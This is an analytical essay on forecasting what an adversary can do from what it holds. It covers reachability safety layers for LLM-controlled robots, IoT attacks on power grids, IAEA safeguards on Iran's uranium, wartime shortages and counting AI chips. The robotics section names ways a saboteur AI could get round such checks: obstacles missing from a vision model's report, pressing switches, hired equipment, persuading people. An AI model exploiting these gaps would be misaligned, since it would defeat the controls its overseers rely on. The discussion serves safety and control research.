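Several groups have recently put a reachability check between a language model and a robot. *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, built at the Technical University of Munich. The language model reads an instruction and the robot's current position and proposes a series of movements. A separate safety layer then works out everywhere the robot could be at each step. It has no formula for the robot's behaviour, so it calculates these regions from recordings of past movements, with an allowance for noise and gaps in the data. If any region overlaps an obstacle, the layer adjusts the plan. If it can't find a safe version, the robot makes a manoeuvre that brings it to a stop.

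The check doesn't depend on why the model proposed a dangerous movement, so it should work as well against sabotage as against a mistake. It assumes that the obstacles stay still, that the robot senses all of them instantly, and that the recordings are representative enough to bound how the robot will behave.

*Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to two robots, a four-legged one with a camera and a small car without one. A language model can suggest actions but cannot issue commands. For each robot, the checker tests the suggested action against that robot's position and input limits, and if any test fails, the robots hold still or stop. The approach worked in laboratory trials with a clear path and with a person moving through the scene.

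The safety check still relies on an AI model. A vision-language model reports where the obstacles are in the camera images, and the checker turns its report into regions to avoid, with some extra space for error. The language model can't drive the car through a wall on the checker's list of obstacles, but the checker might approve a path into a wall that the vision model left out of its report. Against an adversary, the list would have to come from sensors that the AI can't influence.

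Other recent work gives weaker assurances. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) calculates reachable sets for camera-guided controllers by replacing the camera with a learned model of what it would see. Its guarantees apply to the machine with the simulated camera, and it leaves extending them to the real one for later work. *ShieldVLA* (2026) uses reachability to train robot-control models and reports that this cut a measure of unsafe behaviour by 57% on average. This usefully improves how the models tend to behave, but it doesn't limit what the robots can do.

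Even if a check is sound, it covers only the movements of the robot it is attached to. A robot that never touches an obstacle could still press a switch that starts a much larger machine, and an AI might also use hired equipment or get people to act for it.

### Hijacked appliances and the power grid

An attacker who breaks into internet-connected appliances gains control of many small actuators. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulates attacks on a power grid that manipulate electricity demand through many air conditioners and heaters at once. The simulated attacks caused local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large-scale blackouts. In a model of the Polish grid, the failures affected 86% of the electricity demand.

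In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) repeated the exercise with a more detailed model of the grid's automatic protections. These protections disconnect overloaded lines, for example, and cut power to selected groups of customers, but not to places such as hospitals, before a problem can spread. They simulated a North American regional network with more than 5,000 connection points. The most powerful attacks, in which the attacker controlled more than 8 million air conditioners, could split the network into separate islands or force some controlled power cuts, but none blacked out the whole system.

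The two groups closely agreed on how much power the attacker would control. Their results differed mainly because the later study included more of the grid's response. Similarly, the platoon's safety depended on the cruise control that was pulling the vehicles back into place. The reachable set depends on both the total megawatts an attacker controls and all the responses that counteract them.

*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) found that an attacker who knew more about the grid could do more harm than the 2019 study, which Cardenas had also worked on, suggested. The 2019 simulations covered particular patterns of attack, whereas a reachable set has to cover every input the attacker could choose. Nobody can compute that set exactly for a network with thousands of connection points, so the forecast that a blackout is very difficult to cause is based on the attacks researchers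 have thought to try.

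## Counting nuclear material: how inspectors turn stocks into warning times

Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon in practice needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, fissile materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. This shared requirement makes nuclear weapons easier to forecast than attacks on a power grid, which nobody can list in full. Making either material takes large, specialised plants. Both are also radioactive, so inspectors can identify them with instruments and measure how much a country has. For these reasons, forecasting what an opponent can do from what it holds is most developed in nuclear arms control, and researchers now want to count AI chips in a similar way.

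Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that matters for weapons. Enrichment raises that share to about 4.5% for the fuel in Iran's Bushehr power station and to roughly 90% for weapons-grade material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, counts uranium as highly enriched from 20%. Governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA under safeguards agreements, and its inspectors check the declarations. Analysts use the results to estimate how soon a country could have enough material for a weapon, and so how much warning other countries would get.

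### Significant quantities and conversion times

The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, the amount in about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Uranium enriched to less than 20% would need much more processing, so its threshold is higher, at 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

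Inspectors also have to notice a loss soon enough for governments to respond. The IAEA therefore estimates each material's conversion time, which is how long a state would take to turn it into finished metal components. Its timeliness goals, the deadlines for detecting the loss of a significant quantity, roughly follow these conversion times.

| Material the state starts with | Conversion time | Usual timeliness goal |
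|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Unused compounds of either, including mixtures and scrap | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Either material inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. A real programme would probably take longer, so the estimates are cautious. The detection goals are less cautious, because a state that took highly enriched uranium the day after a monthly inspection could, by the IAEA's figures, finish the components at least a week before the inspectors came back.

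### The material balance

Inspectors start from the plant's accounts. Over a set period, usually a year, the operator measures the material that was there at the start (B), everything that came in (R), everything that went out (S) and what remains at the end (E). The difference between what should remain and what does remain is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = B + R − S − E

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 500 and ships 480, it should have 120 left. If the operator finds only 117, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kilograms.

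Those 3 kilograms may never have left the building, because some material sticks to pipes and equipment, and every measurement has an error. A small MUF doesn't prove that nothing is missing, either. The IAEA lists "diversion into MUF" among the ways a state might conceal a theft, in which the state takes an amount small enough to pass for ordinary error.

The problem is worst at reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of fuel a year. Used fuel is about 1% plutonium, so at that rate the plant would process about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year. A 1% measurement error would put the accounts out by 80 kilograms, which is ten significant quantities.

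An inspector who raised the alarm at every discrepancy of 8 kilograms would often raise false alarms. Suppose the 80 kilograms is one standard deviation and the errors follow a bell curve. To limit false alarms to one year in 20, the inspector has to ignore any discrepancy below about 130 kilograms. A loss would then have to reach about 260 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities, for the inspector to have a 95% chance of noticing it. Detecting a loss of 8 kilograms that reliably would require measurements accurate to 0.03% of the year's plutonium.

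Closing the accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft. A month's plutonium is about 670 kilograms, and a 1% error on that is about 6.7 kilograms, less than one significant quantity. But a state could take 8 kilograms over a year by removing about 670 grams a month, a tenth of the monthly error. Adding up the 12 monthly balances would help if the errors were independent, because they would partly cancel, leaving an annual error of about 23 kilograms. If the same badly calibrated instrument caused them all, they would add up to 80 kilograms again.

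These calculations leave out errors in measuring what is still inside the plant, so the real situation could be worse. Cochran (1998), a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that IAEA safeguards could not detect diversion from several important types of nuclear facility. Accounting works much better at small sites. In a laboratory with 10 kilograms of plutonium, a 1% error is only 100 grams.

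### Seals, cameras and undeclared sites

A state might also deceive inspectors. According to the IAEA's glossary, it could falsify its records, replace fuel it has removed with dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. Inspectors therefore take their own measurements and send samples to laboratories.

Inspectors can't measure everything at every visit, so they fit seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last measurement, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. As long as both are intact, inspectors can rely on the earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge.

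Inspectors also test containers at random. Suppose a store has 200 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and the state has emptied four of them to get a significant quantity. An inspector who tests 32 containers has about an even chance of finding at least one empty one. Testing 87 raises the chance to 90%. The state could instead take 40 grams from every container, leaving none empty. To find that loss, inspectors would need measurements accurate to better than 2%.

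None of this helps with a site that inspectors don't know about. The IAEA used to concentrate on declared material at declared sites, but it changed its approach in the 1990s after undeclared nuclear work was discovered in several countries, including Iraq. This led to the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement under which states provide more information and inspectors can visit more places.

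The IAEA now also looks for every plausible way in which a particular country could acquire a significant quantity. A route might begin with used fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret work at a declared plant, and finish at a hidden one. The IAEA deliberately does not consider whether the country intends to follow any of these routes, much as the American "capabilities doctrine" required officers to report what an enemy could do. The analysis is feasible because there are few suitable materials and few ways to obtain them. One gap in the rules is that a country may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other than weapons, such as submarine fuel, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

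### Is the significant quantity too high?

Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine argued in the 1990s that a state could make a weapon with far less material than the IAEA's threshold amounts. The NRDC called the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium "not technically valid or defensible" and proposed cutting them by a factor of about eight, which would lower the plutonium threshold from 8 kilograms to 1.

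The IAEA's significant quantity includes the material a state would unavoidably lose during conversion and manufacturing. It is therefore the amount a state would need to divert, which is more than the amount in the finished weapon. In its glossary, the IAEA also warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction.

Allowing for losses is reasonable in a typical estimate, but it makes the significant quantity a poor minimum for a weapon. A forecast that a state cannot build one has to use the least material that a competent maker who wastes very little would need. If the NRDC is right, a state with 5 kilograms of plutonium has enough for several weapons, although that is less than the IAEA's figure for one.

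A lower threshold would be much harder to enforce, though. The 80-kilogram error at the reprocessing plant would equal 80 significant quantities instead of ten. In the store with 200 containers, a thief would need only half the contents of one container, so an inspector would have to test 100 containers for a 50% chance of finding the loss and 180 for a 90% chance. The new definition would give a more realistic picture of what the instruments can miss, but it would not make them more accurate. The dispute matters less for a country with a large stock, which has enough for a weapon under either figure.

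### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one weapon after deciding to do so. For uranium, analysts estimate it from the country's stock and its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In simplified form,

T = p + W / (c × r)

where p is the time needed to prepare the plant, W the enrichment work still to do, c the number of centrifuges and r the work that each one does per week. Twice as many centrifuges would halve the second term. Enriching the stock in advance reduces W, so a country can shorten its breakout time considerably without openly making weapons-grade uranium.

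The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited both inputs. It allowed about 5,000 working centrifuges at Iran's main enrichment plant and 300 kilograms of low-enriched material. American officials calculated that these limits would keep the breakout time at about a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days.

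A country that is 12 days from having enough material for a bomb is further than that from having a bomb, because it still has to build the weapon. Breakout estimates usually assume that the country uses its known plants. If it has a hidden one, it could produce the material sooner, and other countries might not notice that it had started.

### Iran's stockpile before the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), a report from February, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on that day. Most of it, 9,040.5 kilograms, was in the form that centrifuges use.

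| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) | Significant quantities, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |

The last two columns assume that all the uranium was at the top of its range, and they treat the 20% material as highly enriched. The uranium enriched to 60% made up about 5% of the weight but nearly two thirds of the significant quantities. That 60% material is the basis for the common statement that Iran had enough for ten weapons if it enriched the material further, as in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. With the NRDC's lower threshold, the same 440.9 kilograms would count as about 85 significant quantities.

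Inspectors had verified nearly all of this material, 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms, and the IAEA estimated the rest from the plants' past operating records and information Iran had provided. The unverified 8 kilograms contained about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, a fifth of a significant quantity.

Inspectors knew much less about Iran's centrifuges. They lost access to the workshops that made and assembled the machines when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. In June 2022 Iran removed monitoring equipment that the IAEA had installed under the 2015 agreement. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and some of their parts, and could not restore it. Inspectors could still count the machines in the declared plants, but not any that Iran had made and kept elsewhere. So even before the strikes, the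 breakout estimates relied on a good figure for the stock but only a partial one for c.

### What the strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026 left unknown

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iran later let inspectors return to most of the sites unaffected by the bombing, but to none of the affected ones. By the end of July, the IAEA had reminded Iran that the monthly check on highly enriched uranium was overdue.

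The uranium could have been under rubble, in tunnels or somewhere else. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. They also showed activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. The IAEA said it could not confirm the nature or purpose of the activity at those plants without visiting them.

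On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped for a second time. Before the war, the IAEA had said it could not verify the size of the stockpile at the affected sites. In June, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) extended this finding to Iran's whole stockpile. Since the war began, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station.

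Another enrichment plant makes the estimate even harder. Iran declared it to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential November report in which the IAEA said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran has told the IAEA only that the plant was among the sites attacked.

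As of November 2026, inspectors' access was still in dispute. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge about the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). Iran also worried about the confidentiality of the IAEA's work, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on the nuclear programme.

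Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS. Other countries used to be able to estimate fairly precisely what Iran could do, and how soon, by using counts of its uranium, though such counts can't establish what Iran intends.

Some of that information is still useful. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so the stock does not shrink with age. Dawn reported that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of the 60% material had survived the 2025 strikes. In March 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said a significant amount was probably in the tunnels at Isfahan. It is therefore prudent to assume that Iran still has enough for several weapons. But the June 2025 figure is an upper limit only if Iran has not enriched more since then, and nobody outside Iran can check that.

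The time Iran would need is much less certain. Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands*, described the stock as enough for nine or ten bombs "within a few weeks of processing". That estimate is realistic only if Iran can reach the material and has a working plant to enrich it in. It may be about right if Iran has moved the material to a hidden plant with centrifuges that inspectors never counted, but breakout could take much longer if the material is buried and no plant works. The strikes probably lengthened Iran's breakout time by destroying its known plants, but they also left other countries far less able to estimate it.

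Even if inspectors return, they may not be able to account for all the uranium. Suppose Iran shows them 400 of the 440.9 kilograms and says the bombing destroyed or scattered the rest. That might be true, but inspectors might have no way to check it. The missing 41 kilograms would contain almost 25 kilograms of uranium-235, very nearly a significant quantity.

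## Shortages that opponents overcame and shortages that stopped them

An accurate count of an opponent's supplies can still lead to a bad forecast, because opponents respond to shortages. Governments have often predicted that an enemy would run out of something it needed to fight a war or build a weapon. Several of these predictions failed even though the shortage was real.

### Chilean nitrate in 1914

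High explosives require nitric acid, which manufacturers in 1914 made mainly from sodium nitrate mined in Chile. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned in 1903 that a great power would be almost incapable of fighting if its enemy could stop exports from Chile's few harbours (quoted in Travis, 2015, *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*).

*Starving German Guns*, a London *Standard* article reprinted in a New Zealand newspaper in November 1914 (Papers Past), predicted that the Royal Navy would cut Germany off from the nitrates it needed to make nitric acid for explosives. Its author thought that a country without nitric acid would have to defend itself with bows and arrows. The author knew that electricity could turn nitrogen from the air into nitrates, but thought it improbable that Germany had mastered the method.

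The navy did cut off direct supplies after defeating a German squadron near the Falkland Islands that December. Ostwald was also right that explosives needed nitric acid, but he had left out some ways of making it. German companies already had two other methods of capturing nitrogen from the air. One made calcium cyanamide, which releases ammonia when heated with steam. The other, the Haber-Bosch process, combined nitrogen and hydrogen directly into ammonia at high pressure and had been in commercial use since September 1913. A further step, which Ostwald had helped to develop before he published his warning, turned the ammonia into nitric acid.

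In 1913, Chile supplied 52% of the nitrogen Germany used, while cyanamide and Haber-Bosch together supplied less than 5%. Most of the imported nitrate went to farms, however. The army needed at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month, which would have contained about 27,000 tons of nitrogen a year if it had all been TNT. That is an eighth of what the country used in 1913. Losses in manufacturing would raise the figure, but German gasworks alone produced ammonia containing 92,000 tons of nitrogen. Germany's main shortage was of plants to turn ammonia into nitric acid.

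Nitrate stocks gave Germany time to build nitric acid plants. The retreating Belgian army had left more than 20,000 tons of Chilean nitrate at Antwerp, and German companies held more. The chemical company BASF began making concentrated nitric acid from Haber-Bosch ammonia in May 1915, five months after the Battle of the Falkland Islands. Travis finds that munitions depended heavily on cyanamide for much of the war, although Haber-Bosch usually gets the credit for defeating the blockade. Even in 1918, BASF made 140 tons of acid a day, while Hoechst, which had started with cyanamide, made 375.

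The forecast was reasonable. Bastias Saavedra's *Nitrate Production in Latin America* repeats a judgement that Germany would have lost the war by 1915 if it had been unable to make synthetic nitrogen.

### Germany's raw materials in 1940

British officials made a similar forecast in the next war. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, describe a belief at the time that German industry would collapse within weeks without Swedish iron ore. The Joint Intelligence Sub-Committee was more cautious in *The Present Situation in Germany*, completed on 20 June 1940. It estimated that Germany could keep fighting until early autumn and probably until the end of the year. After that, it expected shortages of oil, textiles and various metals to affect the war effort seriously.

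The committee believed that Germany had long been putting all its resources into the war, but the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) found from German records and interviews with surviving leaders that it had not. Many factories ran only one shift a day, few women had entered industry, and in 1940 and 1941 Germany generally produced fewer arms than Britain. When its leaders called for full production in 1942, they had unused capacity to draw on, and arms production tripled.

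Conquest also gave Germany access to nearly every scarce import except oil and rubber. It added 17 million tons of steel capacity to Germany's original 23 million, although the Germans never managed to use it all. The committee had allowed for the occupied territories, including France, so its larger mistake was probably misjudging how much slack the German economy had.

In fairness, the forecast assumed that Germany would keep fighting at the same intensity, but the campaign in France ended within days. The committee also put oil first on its list, and oil did become the critical shortage, but only four years later.

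Germany had expected a blockade. According to Harrison and Voth, its leaders remembered the hunger and revolution of 1918 and had spent the 1930s trying to make the country self-sufficient in iron ore, oil and rubber. An opponent who also foresees a shortage may start adapting before the forecaster begins to estimate its supplies.

### Ball bearings in 1943

American planners looked for products that all of German industry needed, and one they chose was ball bearings, which let machine parts turn with little friction. Plants around the town of Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply. The planners reasoned that bombing those plants to destruction would also reduce production of aircraft, tanks and guns.

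On 17 August 1943, 200 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 were lost. Production there in September was 35% of its previous level. A second raid in October again damaged the plants severely, but the Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers and did not return for four months.

The Germans used the pause to give one official first call on workers and materials, move production to other sites and redesign equipment to use other kinds of bearing. They also had substantial stocks, and repairs were easier because the raids had damaged buildings more than the machine tools inside them. By the autumn of 1944, production was back to its earlier level despite further raids. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

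The planners were right that Germany needed bearings, but they treated its usual consumption as the minimum, like the besiegers who assumed that a town must eat a tonne of grain a day.

### Mancur Olson on essential goods

The American economist Mancur Olson used the bearing raids to make a general argument in 1962, and extended it the next year in a book on British food supplies. According to a VoxEU column on his work, he thought almost no single good was essential, because a good has many uses, some vital and some trivial, and people who lose part of their supply give up the trivial uses first. Olson concluded that necessity depends on "the type of use" rather than the type of good. Many German machines, for example, had ball bearings where plain ones would have done.

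Suppose vital uses account for 40% of a country's normal consumption of a good, and an attack halves the supply. A planner who assumes that every product needs a fixed amount of the good will expect war production to halve. On Olson's reasoning, the country still has enough for every vital use, with a tenth of its normal supply left over. Olson criticised methods of choosing bombing targets that relied on fixed proportions, because they assumed away the enemy's main defence.

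Substitution also works across goods. A country short of food can move workers and land into farming, giving up something it values less. Olson argued that a dollar's worth of food had about the same strategic value at the margin, meaning for the last small amount bought or lost, as a dollar's worth of anything else.

His main example was Britain, which imported nearly two thirds of its calories before the Second World War. By 1942, German attacks on shipping and other wartime pressures had halved food imports from their rate at the start of the war. Yet the calories each person consumed stayed almost constant, and the government never had to ration bread or potatoes during the war. Some countries that grew nearly all their own food fared worse, either because they were poorer and had fewer luxuries to give up or because their economies were too fragmented to shift resources efficiently.

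Olson thought economic warfare could sometimes succeed. He expected substitution to work best in a wealthy economy that had lost only part of its supply, and he cited German synthetic oil as a case where substitution had failed.

### Synthetic fuel in 1944

Germany had little natural oil, so before the war it built plants that made synthetic fuel. Thirteen of these plants produced nearly all its aviation fuel, and three newer ones produced the rest. Allied bombers attacked the plants on 12 and 28 May 1944, and much more heavily after the Normandy landings in June.

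| Period in 1944 | All fuel from synthetic plants (tons a month) | Synthetic aviation fuel (tons a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attacks | 316,000 | 175,000 (April) |
| June | 107,000 | |
| July | | 30,000 |
| September | 17,000 | 5,000 |

The Germans responded much as they had after Schweinfurt, putting another official in charge and using up to 350,000 people to repair and rebuild plants. But a synthetic oil plant was a vast, connected complex that they could not easily split up and move, and this time the bombers kept returning. Leuna, the largest plant, was partly working again about ten days after the first attack and reached 75% of capacity in early July before another raid shut it down. Bombers attacked it 22 times, and its output averaged 9% of capacity from the first raid to the end of the war.

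From May onwards, Germany used more oil than it produced, and its stocks were nearly gone within six months. It cut less urgent uses first. In August, manufacturers reduced the final running-in of new aircraft engines from two hours to half an hour, and the air force shortened pilot training again. These savings kept some aircraft flying but presumably made engines less reliable and pilots less skilled.

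Aircraft production did not make up for the lack of fuel. The air force accepted 3,375 new fighters in September 1944, the highest monthly figure of the war, while the synthetic plants were making 3% as much aviation fuel as in April. Only a minority of these fighters appeared in combat. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey could not determine what happened to the rest, but suggested that many may have lacked fuel or pilots. It also acknowledged that the production figures might be inflated.

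The German offensive of December 1944 depended on capturing Allied fuel, and the Germans lost many armoured units when they failed to get it. Early in 1945, they gathered 1,200 tanks at a crossing of the Vistula to stop the Soviet advance, but the tanks had no fuel to move and Soviet forces overran them.

Two of the oil plants also supplied 60% of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, so bombing the plants brought back the shortage that German chemists had overcome in 1915. Germany again protected munitions production by taking nitrogen from farms, whose planned share fell from 54% to 25% and then to nothing. When there was no more to take, factories filled shells partly with rock salt.

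Together, these cases provide a rough test of Olson's view that partial losses are survivable. The bearings figure below assumes that plants outside Schweinfurt maintained their output.

| Supply | Share left after the loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| German ball bearings, September 1943 | About 68% | None measurable on essential war production |
| British food imports, 1942 | About 50% | Calories per person almost unchanged |
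| German synthetic nitrogen, end of 1944 | About 27% | Farms lost their allocation, then ammunition ran short |
| German synthetic rubber, end of 1944 | About 17% | No sign that it limited the army before the war ended |
| German synthetic aviation fuel, September 1944 | About 3% | Less pilot training and shorter engine tests |

Deeper cuts in supply generally did more damage, as Olson's argument implies. Rubber was an exception, perhaps because tyres last for months while guns use up shells every day. If the war had continued, the rubber shortage would have become critical too.

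Fuel was an exception partly because Germany was already using synthetic fuel, its main substitute for natural oil. In August 1944, Soviet forces took the Romanian oilfields, Germany's largest source of natural oil. Fuel had also been scarce throughout the war, so there was less waste to cut.

Repeated bombing may explain as much of the contrast between oil and bearings as economics does. Leuna alone received about 18,300 tons of bombs, about 50% more than the entire bearing industry. If the Americans had been able to attack Schweinfurt every few weeks, Germany might not have overcome the bearing shortage that Olson uses as his example. They could attack the oil plants that often because they had already defeated the German air force in the spring of 1944, mainly by shooting down its fighters and killing experienced pilots. Those losses also helped keep German aircraft on the ground, so the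 fuel shortage was not the only cause.

### Uranium and the Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, tried to keep uranium away from the Soviet Union by buying up the world's supply. In December 1945 he wrote to the Secretary of War that the United States, Britain and their partners controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium (Groves, 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust*). He thought the Soviet Union could probably not develop its own poor deposits unless it "completely disregarded" costs.

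A few days earlier, Groves had told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in secret. His estimates that autumn ranged from 5 to 20 years. In public he justified them by citing the weakness of Soviet industry, because the uranium monopoly was secret. Gordin observes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that people with more access to secret information tended to predict a longer wait. Physicists who knew less about the ore supply often predicted about five years.

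The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, less than four years after Groves's letter. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) says that Soviet geologists searched the country for uranium, but most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 the Soviets were mining enough to supply industrial-scale enrichment.

Groves had measured control as a percentage, which didn't show whether the uncontrolled supply was enough for a bomb. In his letter, he put the minimum working stock for an atomic project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium. If world output were 4,000 tons a year, for example, 3% of it would be 120 tons. He also noted that, on a horizon of ten years or more, the allies controlled only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that someone might develop regardless of cost. Most of the rest were in the Soviet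 Union and Argentina.

Gordin argues that a shortage of uranium ore and damaged industry slowed the Soviet bomb project, as Groves had expected, but that Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Groves's forecast therefore depended on an assumption about Stalin's priorities as well as an estimate of Soviet uranium supplies.

The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) acknowledged that earlier figures for Soviet uranium reserves had been too low. It raised the number of bombs the Soviets might build by 1955, but still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date after the Soviets had already tested a bomb, three days before President Truman announced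 the test.

### Iraq's magnets

In the 1980s, experts looking for signs of a secret nuclear weapons programme paid close attention to centrifuges, which most of them expected Iraq to use. Governments controlled exports of the special steel and parts that centrifuges need. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had also built an enrichment plant of a kind that almost nobody had considered.

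Iraq used electromagnetic separation to enrich uranium. A machine called a calutron fires a beam of electrically charged uranium through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of uranium-235 more sharply than that of the heavier uranium-238, so the two land in different places. The United States had enriched uranium this way during the Second World War. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reported that American analysts had discounted calutrons because the wartime machines were slow and inefficient.

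They were less of a handicap for Iraq. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992), an account by two of the inspectors, explains that the country had cheap electricity, including hydroelectric capacity that often stood idle. Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data and added modern computer controls, which kept their prototypes running more than half the time. Any research laboratory could buy the materials and components without special permission. For the largest magnets, Iraq ordered rough iron castings from Europe, in shapes that would not arouse suspicion, and finished them in Iraq.

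The main plant, at Tarmiya, had room for 70 large separators. If all of them had worked as designed, they could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. When the war began, only eight were running and another 17 were being assembled. Tarmiya had made about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4%, and less than a gram of anything above 10%. Davis and Kay did not know whether Iraq could have got the whole plant working. They estimated that Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

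Even an accurate count of controlled centrifuge parts could not have revealed this plant. The analysts had ruled out a route because it would have been a poor choice for the United States. Groves had made a similar mistake about expensive ore.

### What separated the cases

Time to adapt mattered in almost every case. Germany had five months between losing Chilean nitrate and opening BASF's acid plant, with stocks to cover part of the gap. In the Second World War, it had four months without a raid on Schweinfurt. The Soviet Union had nearly four years to find uranium. Leuna's repair crews sometimes had less than three weeks between attacks. A forecaster therefore needs to compare how long the opponent's reserves will last with how long a replacement takes to build, and consider whether anyone will keep disrupting the work.

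Slack, the part of its consumption that an opponent could do without, is harder to see from outside. British intelligence thought Germany's economy was fully stretched when it was only partly mobilised, and American planners could not tell how many German bearings were unnecessary. A forecaster who knows only total consumption can do little more than guess how much of it is slack.

The breadth of a loss also matters, but it did not predict failure by itself. Designers could replace bearings one machine at a time, even though nearly every kind of weapon used them, which had made them look like an ideal target. No redesign available in 1944 would have let existing tanks and aircraft run without fuel. A shortage is most dangerous when it affects a whole class of activity and every substitute needs new equipment that the opponent has no time to build.

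These cases can't show how often resource forecasts succeed. Historians remember surprises such as the Soviet bomb, while a government that never starts a weapons programme because it lacks the materials leaves much less to write about. Forecasts that failed may still have identified real obstacles. The lack of ore slowed the Soviet bomb, so Groves had better grounds for predicting a delay than for predicting how many years it would last.

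## Counting AI chips

Several recent proposals would have inspectors count AI chips much as they count plutonium and enriched uranium. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so an accurate count would show which companies and governments could train one. It would also give an upper bound on how many copies of a finished model anyone could run.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three features that make computing hardware easier to control than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large groups of chips, governments can deny people access to them, and regulators can measure how much computing the chips do. Very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all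 advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. A secret factory for leading AI chips is not feasible today because it would be too big and complex.

Large data centres are also easy to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible from above. Analysts use this unit, named after NVIDIA's H100 chip, to add up chips of different speeds.

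### From chips to copies

The number of copies of a model that a stock of chips can run is roughly

copies = (N × r × u) / (f × s)

where N is the number of chips, r the operations each can do per second, u the share of that capacity in use, f the operations needed per token and s the tokens each copy produces per second. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.

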